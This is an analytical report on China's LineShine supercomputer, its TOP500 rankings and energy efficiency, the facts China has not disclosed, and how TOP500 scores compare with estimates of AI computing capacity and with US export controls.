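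El Capitan is clearly more energy-efficient than LineShine. It delivers 60.94 gigaflop/s per watt to LineShine's 52.07, so LineShine draws 42% more power for 21.5% more speed. LineShine's figure comes from a "level 1" power measurement, the least demanding of three grades, and may not be accurate to two decimal places. It is still much higher than OceanLight's reported 30, and almost identical to Frontier's 52.23 in 2022.

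LineShine also leads by 26% on HPCG, a benchmark that depends mainly on memory and communication. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, took this as evidence that LineShine is not a "LINPACK-special", a machine that does well on HPL and little else. Cozma considers earlier Chinese leaders to have been such machines. The scores partly support this view. LineShine's HPCG speed is 1.0% of its HPL speed, about the same ratio as for El Capitan and Frontier, whereas TaihuLight's was about 0.4% by Dongarra's figures. Fugaku, at 3.6%, is much better balanced than any of them.

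Real programs can run at similarly low speeds. In Dongarra's report, a simulation of a brain with 86 billion neurons reached 24.44 petaflop/s on 18,432 LineShine nodes, about 1.1% of those nodes' peak. The report also describes a materials simulation of 1.34 trillion atoms on 12.45 million cores, which kept 90% of its efficiency as the team increased the problem size and the number of nodes together. These results come from the machine's users, but they suggest LineShine was doing large-scale science by the time it was listed.

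### What China has not disclosed

The Shenzhen centre has not said who designed the LX2, which factory makes it or what manufacturing process is used. According to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, the consultancy Jon Peddie Research attributes the chip to Huawei, and the project's pilot phase reportedly ran on servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors. Huawei is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed designer.

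Tom's Hardware suggests that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, made LineShine's chips on its 7-nanometre-class process. This is an inference by elimination, since export controls rule out both TSMC and the most advanced manufacturing equipment. LineShine's energy efficiency is consistent with it, matching that of Frontier in 2022, whose GPUs TSMC made on a 6-nanometre process. But efficiency also depends on a chip's design and clock speed, so it is not enough to establish who made the chips.

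The type of fast memory is also uncertain. Dongarra calls it HBM, the stacked memory used in AI chips. Cozma describes it as eight stacks of 4 gigabytes each. He thinks it is probably not conventional HBM and may have been developed in China.

LineShine's full size is uncertain. Its core count on the TOP500 list corresponds to 22,680 nodes, while Tom's Hardware gives 20,480, the number one of the applications used. Dongarra reports "90+" cabinets, which would hold at least 23,040 nodes, so the benchmark run may have left some out.

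### Why China submitted this machine

Addison Snell, who heads the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters in *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) that he was not surprised China had the fastest machine, but was surprised "they submitted it and want recognition for it". The Shenzhen centre did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, so the explanations below are outsiders' guesses.

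Tom's Hardware mentions reports, without saying where they come from, that LineShine was developed without public funding, and argues that this makes the machine less politically risky to disclose. The reports are hard to reconcile with the machine's location in a national supercomputing centre, and with its listed builder having a name that the 2021 US notice also uses for that centre. Private funding would also have offered little protection from a Commerce Department listing, since the department has based its listings on military uses and American parts.

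If the processor, network and operating system are all Chinese, the United States has no component to cut off. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) describes all of LineShine, from chips to system software, as under Chinese control. This was probably a precondition for submitting it, but it cannot be the whole reason, because OceanLight also has Chinese processors and China never submitted it. Domestic parts are also not entirely safe from sanctions, because a Chinese chip factory may still need foreign equipment. China listed LineShine without naming the LX2's manufacturer, which suggests that it still sees a risk there.

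The Shenzhen centre may have been willing to list LineShine because it has been on the Entity List since 2021, so a TOP500 entry could hardly get it added. This is an inference from the dates, and none of the experts Reuters quoted made the argument. It also doesn't explain why OceanLight and Tianhe-3 remain unlisted, since the organisations behind them, the Wuxi centre and NUDT, are on the Entity List too.

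According to Dongarra, researchers entered 14 projects that used LineShine for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes. Three became finalists for the main prize and three for the climate prize. A well-known machine may help such entries, but a TOP500 listing is not necessary. The team that used OceanLight won in 2021, although that machine was not on the list.

Experts told Reuters that China most likely wanted credit for its chip design. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation went further, saying that China hoped to persuade the world that export controls are useless. Chinese state media emphasized the domestic technology behind the result, both in People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) and in the Global Times's *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global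 benchmarks* (Ma, 2026). This coverage is weak evidence of China's motive, since state media would have celebrated a first place whatever the reason for seeking it.

The choice of machine is better evidence, and it makes recognition the most convincing motive. OceanLight and Tianhe-3, with reported scores of 1.05 and 1.3 exaflop/s, would both have ranked below Frontier in June 2026. Submitting them would have revealed more about China's programme and won it little attention. LineShine offered a clear first place on two benchmarks with a chip designed in China. There was also less to lose by submitting it, because its parts were domestic and its host was already sanctioned.

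### The November 2026 list

The top ten did not change in November, and 27 systems on the list were new, the fewest in its history. The fastest of them, South Korea's Hangang, entered at number 12 with 342.6 petaflop/s.

China had 18 systems, which put it seventh, while the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China's total is still falling because its old commercial clusters are dropping out and almost nothing replaces them. 东方财富网's *TOP500新增28套超算* reports that 14 of the 28 systems that left the list in November were Chinese, though its count of departures and arrivals is one higher than the official figure. But the number of systems is a poor measure of capacity, since LineShine alone supplies 11% of the combined HPL speed of all 500.

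The only new Chinese entry was CTyun HPC, a cloud system belonging to the state-owned operator China Telecom. It combines 56-core processors from Hygon with C588 accelerators from MetaX, a Chinese GPU company. According to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), Hygon's chips had last appeared in a new entry in November 2018. The United States put the company on the Entity List seven months later. China Telecom named both chip suppliers in its submission, which the Shenzhen centre had not done for LineShine.

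## What the rankings show about AI computing power

The TOP500 is a poor guide to AI capacity. It ranks machines by their performance on HPL, a benchmark that measures FP64 arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses, and most large AI clusters are not on the list. Commentators have used the rankings to argue that the United States leads in computing, that China secretly leads, that American sanctions drove China into secrecy, and that LineShine shows export controls have failed. These arguments now matter mostly because of AI, since training the largest models takes enormous amounts of computing.

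### Speed in low precision

Of the TOP500's companion benchmarks, the mixed-precision HPL-MxP is the closest to AI work. LineShine came fourth on it in June 2026, according to TOP500:

| Machine | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |

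LineShine's ratio is low because its processors gain relatively little speed from using lower-precision numbers. By Lockwood's figures, each node has a peak of 120.6 teraflop/s in FP64 and 482.4 teraflop/s in 16-bit formats, only a fourfold increase. *CerebroSim*, a paper on brain simulation, reports that the machine has 22,680 nodes, so its 16-bit peak is about 10.9 exaflop/s.

El Capitan's theoretical 16-bit peak is about four times LineShine's. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) puts it at 22% of the peak of Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips built by Elon Musk's company xAI, or about 44 exaflop/s. HPL-MxP understates this advantage because El Capitan reaches 38% of its 16-bit peak on the benchmark, while LineShine reaches 72%. A machine with faster arithmetic probably spends a larger share of the run waiting for memory and the network.

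### LineShine's AI training run

HPL-MxP still solves linear equations, so a training run is better evidence of AI computing power. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes using LineShine to train a model that compresses satellite images by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The model has 6.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The run used 40,960 of LineShine's processors and a 16-bit number format called BF16. It sustained 1.54 exaflop/s and briefly reached 2.16.

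The sustained speed is 15.7% of what those processors could do in theory. AI engineers call this share "model FLOPs utilisation", and count only the operations the model itself requires. The paper compares it with earlier runs:

- MegaScale, a language-model run on 12,288 Nvidia A100 GPUs, reached 55% and 2.17 exaflop/s. It was faster than LineShine with less than a third as many chips, of a type that Nvidia introduced in 2020.
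- A climate model on AMD GPUs of the type in Frontier reached about 16% and 4.1 exaflop/s.
- A cosmology model on Fujitsu processors of the type in Fugaku reached about 2%.

A utilisation of 15.7% is good for a machine without GPUs. Zhang and colleagues give several reasons why it is not higher. Each processor has eight clusters of cores, and each cluster has only 4 gigabytes of fast memory, so the team had to spread the model's data across many clusters. A cluster reads its own fast memory at 450 gigabytes a second, but reads memory attached to the node's other processor at only 45. AI software is also written mainly for GPUs, and its overheads take up a larger share of the running time on CPUs. Better software could therefore raise utilisation, but even at 100% LineShine would not exceed 10.9 exaflop/s.

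### A cluster of 100,000 H100s

The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, is a useful yardstick because analysts often measure AI capacity in "H100-equivalents". Nvidia rates it at about 989 teraflop/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, and Pilz and colleagues' figure for Colossus implies almost the same. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, half the size of Colossus in March 2025, compares with LineShine as follows:

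- Peak of the cluster in 16-bit: 100,000 × 989 teraflop/s ≈ 99 exaflop/s.
- Peak of LineShine in 16-bit: 22,680 × 482.4 teraflop/s ≈ 10.9 exaflop/s.
- Likely training speed of the cluster: 99 × 40% ≈ 40 exaflop/s, using the average utilisation that Pilz and colleagues assume for large training runs.
- Measured training speed of LineShine: 1.54 exaflop/s.

The cluster's peak speed is nine times LineShine's, and its training speed is about 26 times LineShine's. Only LineShine's training speed was measured. But even at LineShine's utilisation of 15.7%, the cluster would train ten times as fast as LineShine.

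A cluster of 100,000 H100s might take first place on the TOP500. Microsoft's Eagle has 14,400 H100s and scored 561 petaflop/s on HPL, or 39 teraflop/s per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would reach 3.9 exaflop/s, though a larger machine would probably lose some efficiency. The cluster's HPL score would be less than twice LineShine's, while its peak 16-bit speed would be nine times as high.

HPL may understate the AI computing power of newer clusters even more, because some chip designers have given up FP64 speed to make room for low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, for instance, is far slower in FP64 than the H100. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, has already scored 24.4 times as high on HPL-MxP as on HPL.

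### Why so few new machines joined in November 2026

The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, down from 45 a year earlier, according to The Next Platform. 翁 reported that the TOP500's organisers said growth had moved to "AI factories", an industry term for data centres full of AI chips. They also said it had moved from "capability" systems, which are built to run one very large problem, to "capacity" systems, which handle many jobs at once. Shilov (2026) gave the same explanation in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

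The TOP500 is growing much more slowly than the world's AI computing capacity. The combined HPL speed of the 500 machines rose by 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s. AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China's withdrawal does not explain the latest drop in the list's growth, because China had almost stopped adding systems by 2024.

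The growth of AI clusters cannot be the whole explanation, though, because AI clusters can join the list too. The slowest machine on the November list scored 2.857 petaflop/s. At Eagle's speed per chip, about 73 H100s would match that, and they would fit in ten ordinary AI servers. Many company clusters must be large enough to qualify, but their owners have little reason to interrupt paying work for several hours to run a benchmark that has little relevance to their business.

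### Counting AI chips by country

Because the TOP500 misses most of this capacity, Pilz and colleagues, some of whom work at the research organisation Epoch AI, built a separate dataset from company announcements, web searches, records of notable AI models and those TOP500 entries that had many GPUs. They counted a machine if it stood on a single campus, had chips suited to AI training and, when it started operating, reached at least 1% of the speed of the leading AI machine at the time. They included OceanLight, after some doubt about whether its processors were AI chips.

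By this measure, the United States had 75% of 16-bit capacity in March 2025 and China had 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the total, up from less than 40% in 2019. The leading AI machines had become 2.5 times faster each year, compared with 1.45 times for the top machine on the TOP500 between 1994 and 2023.

The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI capacity, including about half of Meta's computing but none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues checked the country shares against other data and consider them fairly robust, but a single large addition could shift them. The US lead is about five to one in 16-bit arithmetic and nearly eight to one if each machine is rated in the shortest number format it supports.

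Newer estimates start from chip sales and trade instead of known machines:

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Location of known AI supercomputers | 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Owners of AI chips at the end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Where AI chips have ended up since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |

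The two Epoch figures for China measure different things. The lower one, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), leaves out smuggled chips and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The higher one, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, comes from customs records and includes chips made in China.

Smuggling could account for much of the difference. Epoch estimated it in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from evidence of resale inside China. The combined estimate is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Before smuggled chips are added, China's share of just over 5% of Stanford's world total is about 0.9 million H100-equivalents. Adding the median raises China's total to roughly 1.5 million, or 9%, and the full range gives 7 to 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's separate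 count of Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because so little information is public.

Even at 15%, China would be far behind the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI alone at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025. LineShine's peak 16-bit speed equals that of about 11,000 H100s. It accounts for 11% of the TOP500's combined HPL speed but less than 1% of China's estimated AI capacity.

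Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a much larger AI installation than LineShine. It has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a paper on AI models for chemistry, describes the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer as exascale, but it is not among the five listed exascale machines. It has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each.

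### The October 2022 export rule

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to both advanced AI chips and American technology for supercomputers. The rule defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in FP64, or 200 petaflop/s in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres), enough space for some 400 server racks. LineShine's FP64 peak is 27 times the FP64 threshold.

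The definition suits simulation better than AI. A cluster of chips with very low FP64 and FP32 speeds could do a lot of AI training and still fall below both thresholds. The rule covered AI chips separately, based on their low-precision speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips.

In October 2023 the department kept the supercomputer thresholds but changed the test for chips. It dropped the data-exchange condition and relied mainly on a score called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Later decisions have mostly been about particular Nvidia chips. Epoch reported that tighter controls halted official exports of the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, in 2025, and that by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China the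 more powerful H200.

These decisions could affect China's AI capacity far more than LineShine does. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The H200 has the same 16-bit peak as the H100, so three million of them would equal about 270 LineShines.

### Testing the arguments

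In November 2025 the TOP500's organisers wrote of "continued US leadership in HPC" (high-performance computing) and called El Capitan the undisputed leader, in a release carried by StorageNewsletter's *SC25* (2025). Judged by HPL scores, the claim of US leadership was reasonable in November 2024, when El Capitan's first score exceeded every leaked Chinese figure. It was weaker in 2022, because OceanLight had probably passed an exaflop/s before Frontier, and it may have been out of date by November 2025, since LineShine's listed year of installation is 2025. The US lead in AI computing is much better established, but the evidence for it comes from chip counts, not the TOP500. Anyone who inferred that lead from Frontier's first place would now have to conclude from LineShine's that China is ahead in AI computing, which is wrong.

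Press reports from 2021 to 2024 that China was secretly ahead were probably right about HPL for about a year, until Frontier's debut, but the claim can't be extended to AI computing power. China's share in Pilz and colleagues' dataset peaked at about 40% in early 2022, and Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether even that peak was real or a result of patchy data. China's AI capacity would have to be several times the highest current estimate to match the United States'.

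The Global Times attributed China's failure to list its machines to fear of US sanctions, and the timing partly supports this. But a missing entry is weak evidence of that fear, because American companies that face no such sanctions also leave their clusters off the TOP500. China's case is unusual because the missing machines belong to state laboratories, which normally want the publicity.

LineShine gave critics of export controls a new example. Peddie, in *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs*, wrote that it proves the controls did not stop China's supercomputing ambitions. For scientific supercomputing that is correct. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* made a broader claim in its headline, but the article itself estimated that Colossus could sustain about 75 exaflop/s in training, nearly 50 times LineShine's speed. (Its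 peak for Colossus is 2.5 times Pilz and colleagues' figure. With theirs, the factor is about 20.)

The controls seem to have had more effect on AI chips. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei's output below half of Nvidia's, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figure unless Huawei's share is far below 4%. The gap between the companies does not measure the effect of the controls alone, since Nvidia had a long head start and American companies spend much more on AI.

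Jimmy Goodrich concluded from LineShine that the United States should also restrict the export and manufacture of CPUs for China. He called the looser treatment of CPUs "a loophole in the current regulations", according to The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*. But the loophole is smaller than he suggests. The chip rules already cover some CPUs with built-in AI units, probably by accident, according to *A Growing Yard*, an analysis by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. LineShine's processor performs 960 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 7,680, well above the 2023 threshold. A foreign factory using American technology would therefore probably already need a licence to make it for a Chinese customer.

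Export limits on finished American CPUs would not have stopped LineShine either, because its processor is a Chinese design. Only the manufacturing part of Goodrich's proposal applies to LineShine. If a Chinese factory made the chips, the relevant controls are on chipmaking equipment.
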